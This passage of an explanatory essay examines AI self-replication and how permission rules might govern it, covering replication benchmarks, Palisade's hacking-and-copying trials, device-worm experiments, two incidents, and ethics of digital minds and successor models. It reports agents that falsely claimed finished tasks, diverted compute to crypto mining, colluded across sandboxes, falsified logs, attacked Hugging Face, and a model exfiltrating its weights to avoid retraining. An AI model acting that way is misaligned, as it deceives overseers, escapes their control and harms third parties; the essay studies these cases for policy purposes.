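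AISI therefore uses RepliBench mainly to rule out replication. A model that fails the component tasks probably can't replicate itself, but one that passes them all might still fail when it has to combine them. The scores can also be too low, because some models claimed to have finished tasks without doing anything, and others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue.

### From 6% to 81%

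In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence at once in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They gave an agent one machine and told it to break into a second, then install a working model there along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. A run counted as a success if the newly installed model answered requests.

| Model | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes in all runs | Weights installed |
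|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) | Qwen's |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) | Qwen's |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) | Qwen's |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 | None |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 | None |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) | Qwen's |
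| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) | Its own |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) | Its own |

The rise for Anthropic's Claude models happened in the nine months between the releases of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and is too large to be due to chance. With 36 runs per model, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6.

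But the agents had a lot of help. Their prompt included a named target and instructions to break in and copy. Each target had a single easy weakness, none of the usual defences, suitable graphics processors and enough disk space. It also held login details that a real website would rarely expose. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the open internet is probably the main obstacle to replication outside tests, and they didn't test whether an agent could do it at scale.

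The last column of the table matters for how a permission rule is worded. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, to install instead. A rule that required permission only when a system copies *itself* would not have covered any of Opus 4.6's 29 successful runs.

The Qwen models did copy themselves. In one demonstration, researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It installed itself on a machine in the United States, that copy installed itself on one in Finland, and the next copy reached one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention. This demonstration shows that a chain is possible on prepared machines, but not how often one would succeed. In repeated runs with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% at the first machine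 to 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

A lineage grows only if each copy makes more than one further copy on average. At a success rate of 33%, this takes more than three tries per copy, and at 6% it takes about 17. A successful replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a figure from the security firm Mandiant that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, so a copy might well make that many tries before anyone noticed it. Growth would then depend mostly on how many vulnerable machines with the right processors the copies could find.

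Security experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubted that the copies would stay unnoticed. The larger Qwen model's files come to about 119 gigabytes, and the experts said moving this much data across a monitored network would look suspicious. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine at companies that work with AI. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science he worried less about a model roaming the internet than about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks. If he is right, a duty to ask before copying matters less than the developer's decision to publish a capable model's weights.

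None of this shows whether a model would copy itself without instructions. In an experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers had fine-tuned it on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the control condition was 0.5%. AISI, by contrast, said there was "not yet evidence" of unprompted attempts, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

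Models sometimes refuse. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, but Opus 4.6 refused in only 4 of 40, and the Qwen models' refusals depended on how the researchers described the task. Refusals therefore provide some protection, but not enough to rely on.

Meanwhile, the companies' own rules on replication have become looser. Anthropic's safety policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026, according to Air and colleagues. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that doesn't hold up releases. Whatever the reasons, these changes show that a permission regime is weak when a company can rewrite it for itself.

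### Television boxes and a large model elsewhere

Palisade's targets all had expensive processors. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a replicator could work without them. Both researchers work at Anthropic. Their results attracted far more attention than Palisade's, partly because press coverage tended to conflate separate experiments.

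In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters (weights), got inference, which means running a finished model, working on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* lists server processors and a Google AI chip among the types, as well as Apple computers.

Zhou and Freeman also ran a model with 26 billion parameters on household gadgets, splitting it across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 300-word page would take about 17 minutes.

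In another experiment, the researchers tested whether an agent could spread across eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and accepted connections without a password. They put the agent on one machine and told it to reach the others and get a model running on each. When the agent ran on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, it succeeded on all eight machines in four of five trials and on seven in the other trial.

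In this test, a large model installed a smaller one, so it does not show a small model replicating on its own. GLM-5.2 did the planning from a separate server throughout, because it takes up more than a terabyte and couldn't fit on the devices. The model it installed on them was Llama 3.1 8B, which is about a ninetieth of its size. Zhou and Freeman warn that a real replicator would have no central point to shut off, but in their test network, turning off GLM-5.2's server would have ended the spread.

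None of the other open-weight models tested could finish the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. They could ask a larger model for help, but according to Tom's Hardware they couldn't make useful requests.

A small replicator would need a single model that fits on cheap devices and can carry out the whole sequence of steps. Zhou and Freeman project that models of up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. They base this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of general ability. The index may be a poor guide here, because the small models can already do many of the individual steps but fail when they have to carry them out in sequence.

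One result does favour their forecast. Small models got better at the setup task once they could read notes from earlier copies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the first generation succeeded 45% of the time and later ones up to 84%. The weights stayed the same, so later copies inherited the improvement through notes, and this is the level where evolution could be fastest.

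The technology site Engadget interviewed two outside experts, Chris Canal and Michael Bailey, for *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026). They had reservations about the timing, how new the threat is, the trivial exploit in the test and the label "self-replicating". The objection to the label seems right, for the reasons above. Because the exploit was trivial, we can learn only so much from the test about protected devices, though plenty of cheap devices have hardly any protection. As for novelty, ordinary malware has long spread through such devices, and one network of hijacked devices, Kimwolf, had more than two million at its peak. AI might add the ability to figure out an unfamiliar device without a programmer's help.

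Some other experts were harsher. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents and told them to spread, and concluded that "the experiment was engineered to succeed". Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration", according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026). Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried because a worm that can improvise might not depend on any central service.

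Such a replicator would also be slow. At the speed of the television boxes, the 9-billion-parameter model would take 28 to 51 hours to set up one new device. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years even at the fastest rate. That figure makes the danger sound more remote than it is, because each new copy would also infect devices. If the number of copies doubled every five days, it would pass two million after about 105 days, provided nobody removed any copies and there were enough vulnerable devices.

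The gain in computing power would be small, though. Zhou and Freeman estimate that a fleet the size of Kimwolf would provide as much inference as about 40 H100s, a common data-centre processor. Air and colleagues put the rental price of two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so anyone with an account could rent the same capacity for $100 to $160 an hour. As long as renting is this cheap, it is a much easier route than hijacking television boxes, and controls on who can pay for compute cover it. The boxes matter mainly because they would be hard to switch off and controls built into data-centre chips wouldn't reach them.

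### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

The two main incidents are useful alongside the tests because nobody told the agents to misbehave in either one. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper linked to the Chinese company Alibaba about building a model called ROME, describes the first. The developers were training ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of which looked like cryptocurrency mining.

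The team at first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. But the alerts kept coming, and when the developers compared the alert times with the training logs, they found that the agent itself had started the activity. It had diverted graphics processors from training to mining and, in one case, opened a remote connection to a computer outside the company. Neither action was part of the agent's assigned tasks or necessary to complete them.

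This was unauthorised use of compute, with no copying or creation of another system. A permission rule covering compute would have applied, but one that only capped the amount might not have prevented it, because the team had already assigned those processors to the training run. The permission would have to specify what the compute was for. Mining also earns money, and a budget of 20 euros restrains an agent only if it has no income, so a spending rule has to cover what an agent receives as well as what it pays out.

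The developers describe the mining as a side effect of training, and nothing in their account suggests that the agent meant to pay for copies of itself. The agent didn't ask permission to mine. A firewall and engineers reading logs exposed the mining, and any rule about spending would need similar monitoring.

### The Hugging Face breach

The second incident was much larger. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit planted software faults. Each agent had its own sandbox and had to submit a secret string to prove it had succeeded. Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026) reconstructs the incident, mainly from an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood, whose staff spent six days on site with limited access.

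Between 30% and 40% of the tasks were faulty, for example because a necessary file was missing. Training had also taught the models never to give up. In May a stuck agent found a way to leave a question where agents in other sandboxes could read it, and some of them answered. By July the agents were communicating on a large scale, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They also falsified their work logs, and 688 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

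According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They reached a limited amount of private data, and some copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. An internal prototype did most of this, with some help from agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said the breach did not affect customer data.

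As reported, no model copied its weights to another company's machines, and OpenAI had started the agents itself. The agents did use other people's servers, which counts as spending resources without permission, and the break-in would have been wrong under any rule. More awkwardly for supporters of permission, the test itself would probably have been approved, because a company asking to run a fixed number of instances in sealed sandboxes in its own data centre is close to the ideal applicant for a class permission. The agents also became more dangerous without any new copies, because what one had learned could reach hundreds of others through messages, and an authority that only counted instances would not have noticed this.

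The power to withdraw permission might have made more difference. On 27 June, OpenAI's security system raised an alert about unusual activity. The engineers on duty saw that the traffic came from the tests and let the tests continue. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI detected unusual activity and connected it to the attack only on 19 July, 22 days after the first alert. If the first alert had automatically suspended approval until somebody outside the team investigated, the runs might have ended in June, provided that person was harder to reassure than the engineers.

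### How soon would a rule be needed?

Agents have already taken compute without permission, so past incidents are enough to support controls on what they spend and which machines they may use. The case for controlling self-copying still depends on a forecast. AISI's view that models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions is a year old and came before Palisade's results. Those results show that copying is no longer the hard part, at least for medium-sized models on suitable machines. Models' ability to find enough such machines and stay on them is largely untested, and could take months or many years to develop.

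Published forecasts are therefore hard to judge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that a more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. Anthropic estimates that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability at the end of 2026, but that estimate doesn't cover when a replicator will appear in the wild. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Cyprus Mail that the likelihood is unknown: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed."

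Anyone who wants to control the release of capable weights probably can't wait for the first real case. On Palisade's test, an open-weight model available by May 2026 succeeded twice as often as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The comparison is rough because the two used different agent software. If open-weight models stay about six months behind closed ones, a regulator who waits to act until a closed model can replicate reliably will have about that long before anyone can download a model that does the same.

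## Population growth and the claims of AI systems to reproduce

So far the case for permission has depended on AI systems doing things that people didn't want. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, then colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describe a worry that would remain even if every AI system were honest and obeyed the law. Digital minds, meaning machines with conscious experiences, desires and the ability to make their own decisions, might have moral status, which means that their interests would count for their own sake, as a person's do. Shulman and Bostrom argue that a naive way of respecting these minds could be disastrous for people, largely because the minds could reproduce so fast.

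### Equal claims and free reproduction

Software can be copied quickly and exactly, so digital minds could multiply about as fast as anyone could build hardware for them. If each one has the same moral status as a person, it seems to have the same claim to a vote and a guaranteed income. But every new voter makes the existing votes count for less, and the money for a guaranteed income grows only as fast as the economy. A society therefore can't allow unlimited reproduction, give every mind equal claims, and also keep the votes and payments worth having.

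Bostrom and Shulman suggest in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, we must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Human population growth poses the same problem in principle, but a population growing at 2% a year takes 35 years to double, which gives governments time to adjust.

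If a digital mind has a million copies and the number doubles every month, there will be 2¹³ million, or about 8.2 billion, after 13 months, roughly one for every living person. The table assumes that everyone alive is a voter and that a world fund has $24.6 trillion a year to distribute, which would pay each person $3,000 if there were no copies.

| Month | Copies | Copies' share of the vote | Equal yearly payment to each person and copy |
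|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 0.01% | $3,000 |
| 10 | 1 billion | 11% | $2,667 |
| 13 | 8.2 billion | 50% | $1,500 |
| 14 | 16.4 billion | 67% | $1,000 |
| 16 | 65.5 billion | 89% | $333 |
| 20 | 1 trillion | 99% | $23 |

The copies go from 11% of the vote to 89% in six months, so a government that waits until they are a sizeable minority has little time to act. In a single country, the copies would reach a majority sooner. A million copies would match an electorate of 64 million after six months, well within the term of most parliaments. By month 14 the payment is below $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty.

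The monthly doubling is invented, and hardware wouldn't keep up with it for long. If each copy drew 100 watts, about as much as a human body, 8.2 billion copies would need 820 gigawatts, nearly a quarter of the world's average electricity output. Three doublings later, they would need almost twice the world's output. Physical limits would stop this growth, but probably too late to protect elections, because 64 million copies would need only 6.4 gigawatts, the output of about six large nuclear reactors. If the hardware doubled every year, the 13 months would become 13 years. That is enough time to pass a law, but without one the outcome would be the same.

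The premise about equal claims is easier to attack. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that equal status doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits to people who need more, and few people think this is unfair to everyone else. If humans cost more to keep alive than digital minds do, a state could fairly pay humans more. The critique also objects that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence for their assumption that digital minds will be cheap to run. That is true, but expensive minds would multiply more slowly, since somebody has to pay for each one.

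Paying by need would limit the fund's cost only briefly. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a case where the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to one. At that ratio, a copy needs $25 a year where a person needs $3,000. The copies would add less than 1% to the fund's cost in month 13 but more than double it by month 20. The objection is right about fairness, but on these numbers paying by need delays the problem by only seven months. A fund could also favor digital minds too much. If it spent every dollar where it did the most good, it would choose a year of life for a digital mind over a day for a human.

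### What copying does to wages

Shulman and Bostrom, citing the economist Robin Hanson among others, think that copying could itself keep the copies from earning a good living, which would leave more of them with claims on the fund. Suppose a copy costs $1 an hour to run and earns $20. Anyone who can pay for the hardware gains $19 an hour by starting another copy, which then competes with the existing ones for work. This continues until the wage falls close to $1 and another copy would make almost no profit. That wage wouldn't support a person who needs $5 an hour for food and rent, or an older digital mind that needs more hardware to do the same job.

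Total output might be enormous by then. Most of the gain would go to the owners of whatever was still scarce, such as chips, land or power stations. People who owned a share of these could be very rich, but people who lived by their labour would depend on the fund, as might many of the minds. Governments could tax the owners, but Shulman and Bostrom expect claims on public money to be "effectively insatiable", because the fund's payments could support more copies.

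A limit on copying would keep wages above the cost of running a copy, much as some professions protect their members' pay by restricting entry. Customers would pay more, and permit holders would keep up to $19 an hour for each copy, which would give people a strong reason to lobby for permits. The limit might still benefit the digital minds themselves, because employers would tend to choose the copies that complained least. Bostrom and Shulman warn that one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an "enormous exploited underclass" whose members had all consented to the work. They also point out that firms and states may create minds without the affection parents usually feel, and they want rules against creating minds whose lives wouldn't be good enough.

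The form of the limit would matter to these minds. Owners already have a reason to delete an old mind and run the newest edition on the same hardware, and Shulman and Bostrom fear that this would lead to huge numbers of very short lives. A cap on how many minds may run at once would strengthen that incentive. Once a cap of 1,000 is reached, for example, an owner can start a new mind only by stopping an old one. A cap on how many minds an owner may create each year wouldn't have this effect, because deleting a mind wouldn't allow the owner to create an extra one.

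### If people could copy themselves

A rule that restricts digital minds merely because they are software would be hard to defend. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of. Any restriction therefore needs another justification, and the obvious candidate is how quickly digital minds can be copied. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what we would do if humans could reproduce as easily.

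Bostrom and Shulman imagine a machine that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Some people would use it to have far more children than they could support, which would soon bankrupt the welfare system, and societies would probably restrict its use. Parents might have to deposit a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or apply for one of a fixed number of permits. If people could make adult duplicates of themselves, we would also expect new voting rules, such as requiring a person who makes duplicates to share her vote with them. If we would accept such rules for ourselves, similar rules for digital minds needn't be discriminatory. Bostrom and Shulman compare such rules to campaign spending laws, which in some places restrict billionaires' speech more than other people's because billionaires can buy so much of it.

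The comparison supports different rules for votes and for income. Vote sharing requires a reliable lineage record but no limit on copying. If a mind with one vote makes 1,023 copies and all 1,024 share that vote equally, the group has as much power as before, so nobody can win an election by copying. A payment for basic needs doesn't divide in the same way. If each mind needs $25, a $3,000 payment supports 120 of them, and the 121st gets nothing, although it never chose to exist. The income problem is therefore a much better reason than the voting problem to impose a requirement before anyone makes a copy.

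A bond would often be enough. Even without interest, a $1,250 deposit would cover 50 years of running a mind that costs $25 a year. No official would have to judge whether the mind deserved to exist. This is permission by class, and it would let the rich create more minds than the poor. A bond also wouldn't stop wages from falling, since creators would gain by posting one whenever a copy would earn more than it costs. Only a quota would stop that, and someone would have to decide how to allocate the permits.

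Vote sharing has problems too. Many creators would be companies, which have no vote to share. If the minds they created got no votes, most digital minds might have none. If the law gave those minds votes, companies would have a reason to create more of them. A copy that had spent ten years apart from its original, with its own work and friends, would also have a good case for its own vote.

How centralized the permission needs to be depends on the problem. A country can decide for itself who votes in its elections and who draws its benefits, so a national authority could handle both. It would have more difficulty protecting wages, because a copy running abroad can compete for any job done over a network. If a country limited copying on its own, its digital population would stay small, but the pay for such jobs would still fall.

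### Whether AI systems have such claims

If current systems have no interests, none of these claims exists yet. Bostrom and Shulman wrote in 2023 that it was unclear whether present or near-term AI systems were conscious to some degree, and that several popular theories of consciousness and moral status left the possibility open. They thought it easier to show that some systems have preferences than that any feel pleasure or pain, because preferences appear in behaviour. But such behaviour may not be enough to establish interests, since a chess program acts as if it wants to win and hardly anyone thinks we wrong it by quitting mid-game.

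For now, the population argument supports very little regulation. A cloud service that starts 1,000 instances at a busy hour probably creates no new claimants. Bostrom and Shulman themselves thought in 2023 that calls for government regulation were premature, given how little anyone knew. Systems have become far more capable since then, but that doesn't show that they have experiences.

Even if some future system has an interest in continuing to exist, it doesn't follow that it has a right to copy itself. A second instance doesn't make the first one live longer, just as having children doesn't extend a parent's life. For software, however, a right to exist and a right to copy overlap, because a mind on a failing machine can survive only if someone copies it to another. Bostrom and Shulman think that such a transfer can count as survival. A total ban on copying would eventually kill every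 digital mind. A right to exist would therefore include a right to transfers and backups, and a rule could allow both by limiting the number of running instances and having a trusted party hold the backups.

Reproduction might instead be a right in itself, as many people think it is for humans. In 1942 the US Supreme Court called it "one of the basic civil rights of man" in a case about a law for sterilising convicted criminals. That law was so cruel partly because it interfered with people's bodies and couldn't be reversed. Refusing to let an AI system copy itself requires no surgery, and the refusal can be temporary, because a stored system can be copied just as easily after 20 years. Approving a copy, however, can't be undone once the copy exists without ending a life. When it is unclear whether a system has interests, this is a reason to be slow both to approve copies and to delete them.

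It is also unclear whether an exact copy is a new individual. Shulman and Bostrom mention that it might be the same person running twice. If so, 1,000 identical copies would have a fair claim to only one vote between them, and the voting problem would be mildest where copying is easiest. But Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, so if the copies suffer, there is 1,000 times as much suffering as with one. Copies also begin to differ as soon as they have different experiences, and there is no obvious point at which one person becomes two.

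Developers could remove one kind of claim by building minds that don't want copies of themselves, since refusing to copy them wouldn't frustrate them. Shulman and Bostrom take seriously the objection that shaping a mind's desires to secure its consent is manipulative, as it might be if parents engineered a child to be obedient. But they see two differences. A programmer has to give a digital mind some set of preferences, whereas parents can leave their child's to nature. An engineered child might also have other desires that conflict with the obedient ones, and a digital mind could perhaps avoid such conflict.

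Even if it is acceptable to design minds that don't want copies of themselves, most of the problem remains. An owner may want copies anyway, and making them against the mind's wishes wrongs it. Bostrom and Shulman list involuntary copying among the abuses from which digital minds may need protection. Other developers may build minds that do want copies, and those are the ones that will multiply. Someone would still need the authority to stop them. A careful developer can settle the matter only for its own systems, so society would need a rule that binds every developer.

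### Objections to limiting reproduction

Strong control over digital minds can look a lot like slavery. Parents teach their children, but adults are free to live by their own values, and over time each generation changes the culture it inherited. If digital minds are in some sense our descendants, anyone who would deny them the same freedom has to explain why they should be treated differently. Rapid growth in their numbers might even be good for civilisation. Human birth rates are falling, and fewer people probably means fewer new ideas. A large population of digital minds could try out many more ways of living and keep those that worked.

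The charge of slavery applies more strongly to owning digital minds and forcing them to work than to limiting copying, since a limit could apply to minds that choose their own jobs and keep their earnings. China's one-child policy greatly harmed many families without enslaving them. Unrestricted copying might itself lead to something closer to slavery if employers filled their servers with copies of whichever mind objected least. As for progress, the ways of living that spread fastest may not be those that anyone, human or digital, would choose on reflection. Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated evolution would override the values of existing electorates.

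A second objection is that limits on reproduction prevent good lives. On the total view in population ethics, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, so refusing to let someone create a happy mind is a loss even though no existing person suffers it. Many people find this hard to accept and prefer a person-affecting view, on which morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people", a slogan Shulman and Bostrom take from the philosopher Jan Narveson. A strict version of that view implies that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born, so Shulman and Bostrom give the total view at least some weight.

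On the total view, the harm done by a limit depends mostly on how long it lasts. Bostrom and Shulman observe that on such views a happy life counts as much in a thousand years as it does today. A limit that held for 50 years and then made way for an enormous population would do relatively little harm, while a permanent one could be among the worst mistakes ever made. Anyone who accepts the total view should therefore care a great deal about how a permission regime ends.

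Shulman and Bostrom also suggest a compromise in which digital minds would eventually have 99.99% of all resources and people 0.01%. They think this would be almost as good as possible for the digital minds and perhaps 90% as good as possible for people, because the digital economy would be so large. The economy would need to grow to 10,000 times its present size before people's 0.01% matched what they have now. People would also need some assurance that the digital minds would keep the agreement once they held nearly everything.

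### A right to own without a right to reproduce

Some of the best-developed proposals for AI rights don't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that people would be safer if highly capable AI systems could make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They mean systems that are at least as capable as people and have different goals from ours. Owners who discovered this difference would switch the systems off or retrain them, so the systems have a strong reason to act before their owners do.

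They describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. In their model, each side gets 3,000 units of value if humans and AIs leave each other alone, and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. They argue that a legal right not to be switched off wouldn't reliably help, because it benefits AIs only by making people worse off, and AIs would expect people to take it back.

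Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI might provide a cancer treatment in return for computing power, and the two sides could make millions of these bargains, each small enough for a court to enforce. If future trade adds more than 2,000 to each side's 3,000, peace is worth more than a successful surprise attack. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing, so peace depends on each side trusting the other. The payoffs are invented, and the model treats all AIs as one rational player.

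Salib and Goldstein would still allow some control over AI systems. They explicitly reject an AI right to reproduce, because an AI that could count on help from enough copies of itself might no longer need to trade with people. For similar reasons, they also oppose rights to self-improvement and comprehensive privacy.

A limit on copying could even strengthen Salib and Goldstein's case for trade. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in fees, so she pays Betty, a slower accountant, $300 to do it. But if Alice could start a copy of herself for $10 an hour, the copy would do the return for $5 and Betty would lose the job. Betty's job therefore depends on a limited supply of copies, and Salib and Goldstein expect a shortage of chips or energy to limit it. When every chip is busy, an extra copy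 of Alice has to replace one that is billing $1,000 an hour, so it again makes sense to hire Betty.

They add that this fails if energy is the scarce resource, since people need energy to live and a more efficient AI would use it all itself. A legal limit on copies would make Alice's time scarce before energy ran short. But neither kind of scarcity guarantees that Betty's pay would cover her rent, so trade may keep people employed without ensuring that they earn enough to live on.

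Salib and Goldstein differ most from supporters of a strict permission regime on spending. An AI that needed approval for each payment couldn't reliably promise to pay, because the permission-giver might refuse when the money was due. Few people would sign a contract on those terms. Approving a budget in advance would work better. Salib and Goldstein prefer to give AIs duties along with rights, such as reporting what they use their computing power for and not buying weapons or political influence. The penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI gain power, since the breach may not have caused any damage yet. Letting AIs own property would also make a rule about copying harder to enforce. An AI with money could pay a person to make the copy, so the rule would have to cover that person too.

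Treating AI systems like corporations would be another way to resolve the conflict between equal claims and free reproduction. Anyone can set up a company in a few days for a small fee, and most countries don't limit how many companies exist. This does no harm to elections or welfare systems because companies have neither votes nor a guaranteed income. AI systems could likewise own property and trade without having either. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on votes for AI systems, but point out that non-citizens often have secure contracts and property without being able to vote. However, the arrangement is fair to companies only because a company can't suffer. If AI systems can suffer, denying them any claim to support needs a much better justification than convenience.

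### Giving up control by choice

People might drop the limits even without pressure from AI systems. Someone who has talked to a digital companion every day for ten years may want it to have rights, and a widow may want the same for a digital copy of her husband. A court might rule that an existing anti-discrimination law covers such minds. Granting these protections could be humane, and would be hard to reverse. It could happen if enough people believe the minds are conscious, whether or not the minds are.

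A society would therefore have to adopt a limit on copying or a vote-sharing rule before giving digital minds full votes. If digital minds got full votes while anyone could still copy them, they could repeal any later limit once they became the majority, which takes 13 months in the example. But if the limit comes first, people who benefit from it may never recognise the claims of any digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have often used similar arguments for privileging their own group to justify oppressing others.

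Part of the answer may be to preserve the option of compensating AI systems later. Bostrom and Shulman argue that AI systems may deserve compensation for restrictions imposed for public safety, and that it could come once the danger has passed. This is possible only if the systems still exist in some form. They suggest storing enough information to reconstruct the most advanced ones, and think it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of the cost of running a system on this. The body that grants permission could make such storage a condition of every approval, with the files sealed so that nobody could use them to start unapproved copies.

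## Permission to build more capable successors

Limiting the number of AI systems may be enough if every new system is a copy, because one set of tests covers all the copies. But a successor may have abilities that nobody has tested. For example, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of Palisade's replication trials, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%. An official who approved copies of Opus 4 because of its low success rate would have learnt almost nothing about Opus 4.6.

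The Beijing red line set the same condition for copying and self-improvement, but they need different kinds of permission. An authority can approve copies by class because it knows what it is approving, but it can't do this for a successor that doesn't exist yet. The proposals of late 2026 therefore deal mostly with how long people should have to study a new model before it helps build the next one, and who may stop it.

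### How flaws could build up

National Law Review reports one AI company's warning that misalignment, meaning aims or habits the developers didn't intend, could compound with each generation of AI systems until people lose control.

1. A model that does AI research affects its successor by writing training code, choosing training examples and marking the results.
2. Some of its flaws pass to the successor, where they may be worse or harder to find.
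3. New models arrive faster than people can examine them.
4. Therefore flaws build up until nobody can correct them.

AI systems already do some of this research. According to Rediff, Michael Sellitto, who heads Anthropic's Asia-Pacific policy work, told a conference in India that Claude led about 3% of the work of building a new model in March 2026 and 26% in August. He thought models might train the next generation without human oversight as early as 2027 if nobody intervened. The percentages are Anthropic's own, and the work Claude "led" may still have involved a lot of human help.

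The weakest step in the argument for requiring permission is the claim that flaws pass from one model to the next and get worse. A flaw in the old model can reach the new one only through the code, training examples or grades that the old model contributed, so many flaws may not be passed on. Suppose that each generation would have 20% more flaws than the last if nobody checked, and that reviewers find and fix 10% of them. The number of flaws then grows by a factor of 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 per generation and roughly doubles after nine generations. If reviewers fix more than one flaw in six, the number falls. Nobody has measured either rate for real models, so we don't know whether flaws would increase or decrease.

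Slowing the generations down helps in both cases. At 12 generations a year, nine generations take nine months, and at four a year they take more than two years. Reviewers with more time may also catch more flaws, but this assumes that a longer examination would find them. If a model recognises tests and behaves well in them, 90 days of the same tests may reveal no more than 14 days would. AI tools could also speed up the examination, not just the building, which would weaken the claim that people can't keep up.

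### A wait that ends by itself

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, independent evaluators who work inside each company, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace AI progress in general. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait.

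Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that for the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research aimed at developing future models. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

On its own, a waiting period is a weak form of permission, because silence counts as consent once the time is up. American drug trials work similarly. A company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration before testing a new drug on people, and it may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The power to extend the wait would give the AI agency a similar way to object. Amodei's testing proposal goes further. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that regulators could block internal training and deployment, as well as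 commercial releases, if they found the risks unacceptable.

A 14-day wait may be too short to learn anything important. Last summer OpenAI took 22 days to connect the first alert about its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, so a 14-day wait that began with the alert would have ended eight days before OpenAI made the connection. Examiners who are looking for trouble should be quicker than engineers who have explained it away. Amodei wrote that Anthropic may lengthen the period, and that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the gap between what he recommends and what his company does to pressure from investors and competitors.

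Anthropic has also delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei credits the delay with helping staff find and fix over 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. This is some evidence that extra time is useful, although the total doesn't show how many of the issues were serious, and such issues are probably easier to find than a hidden fault in a model's aims.

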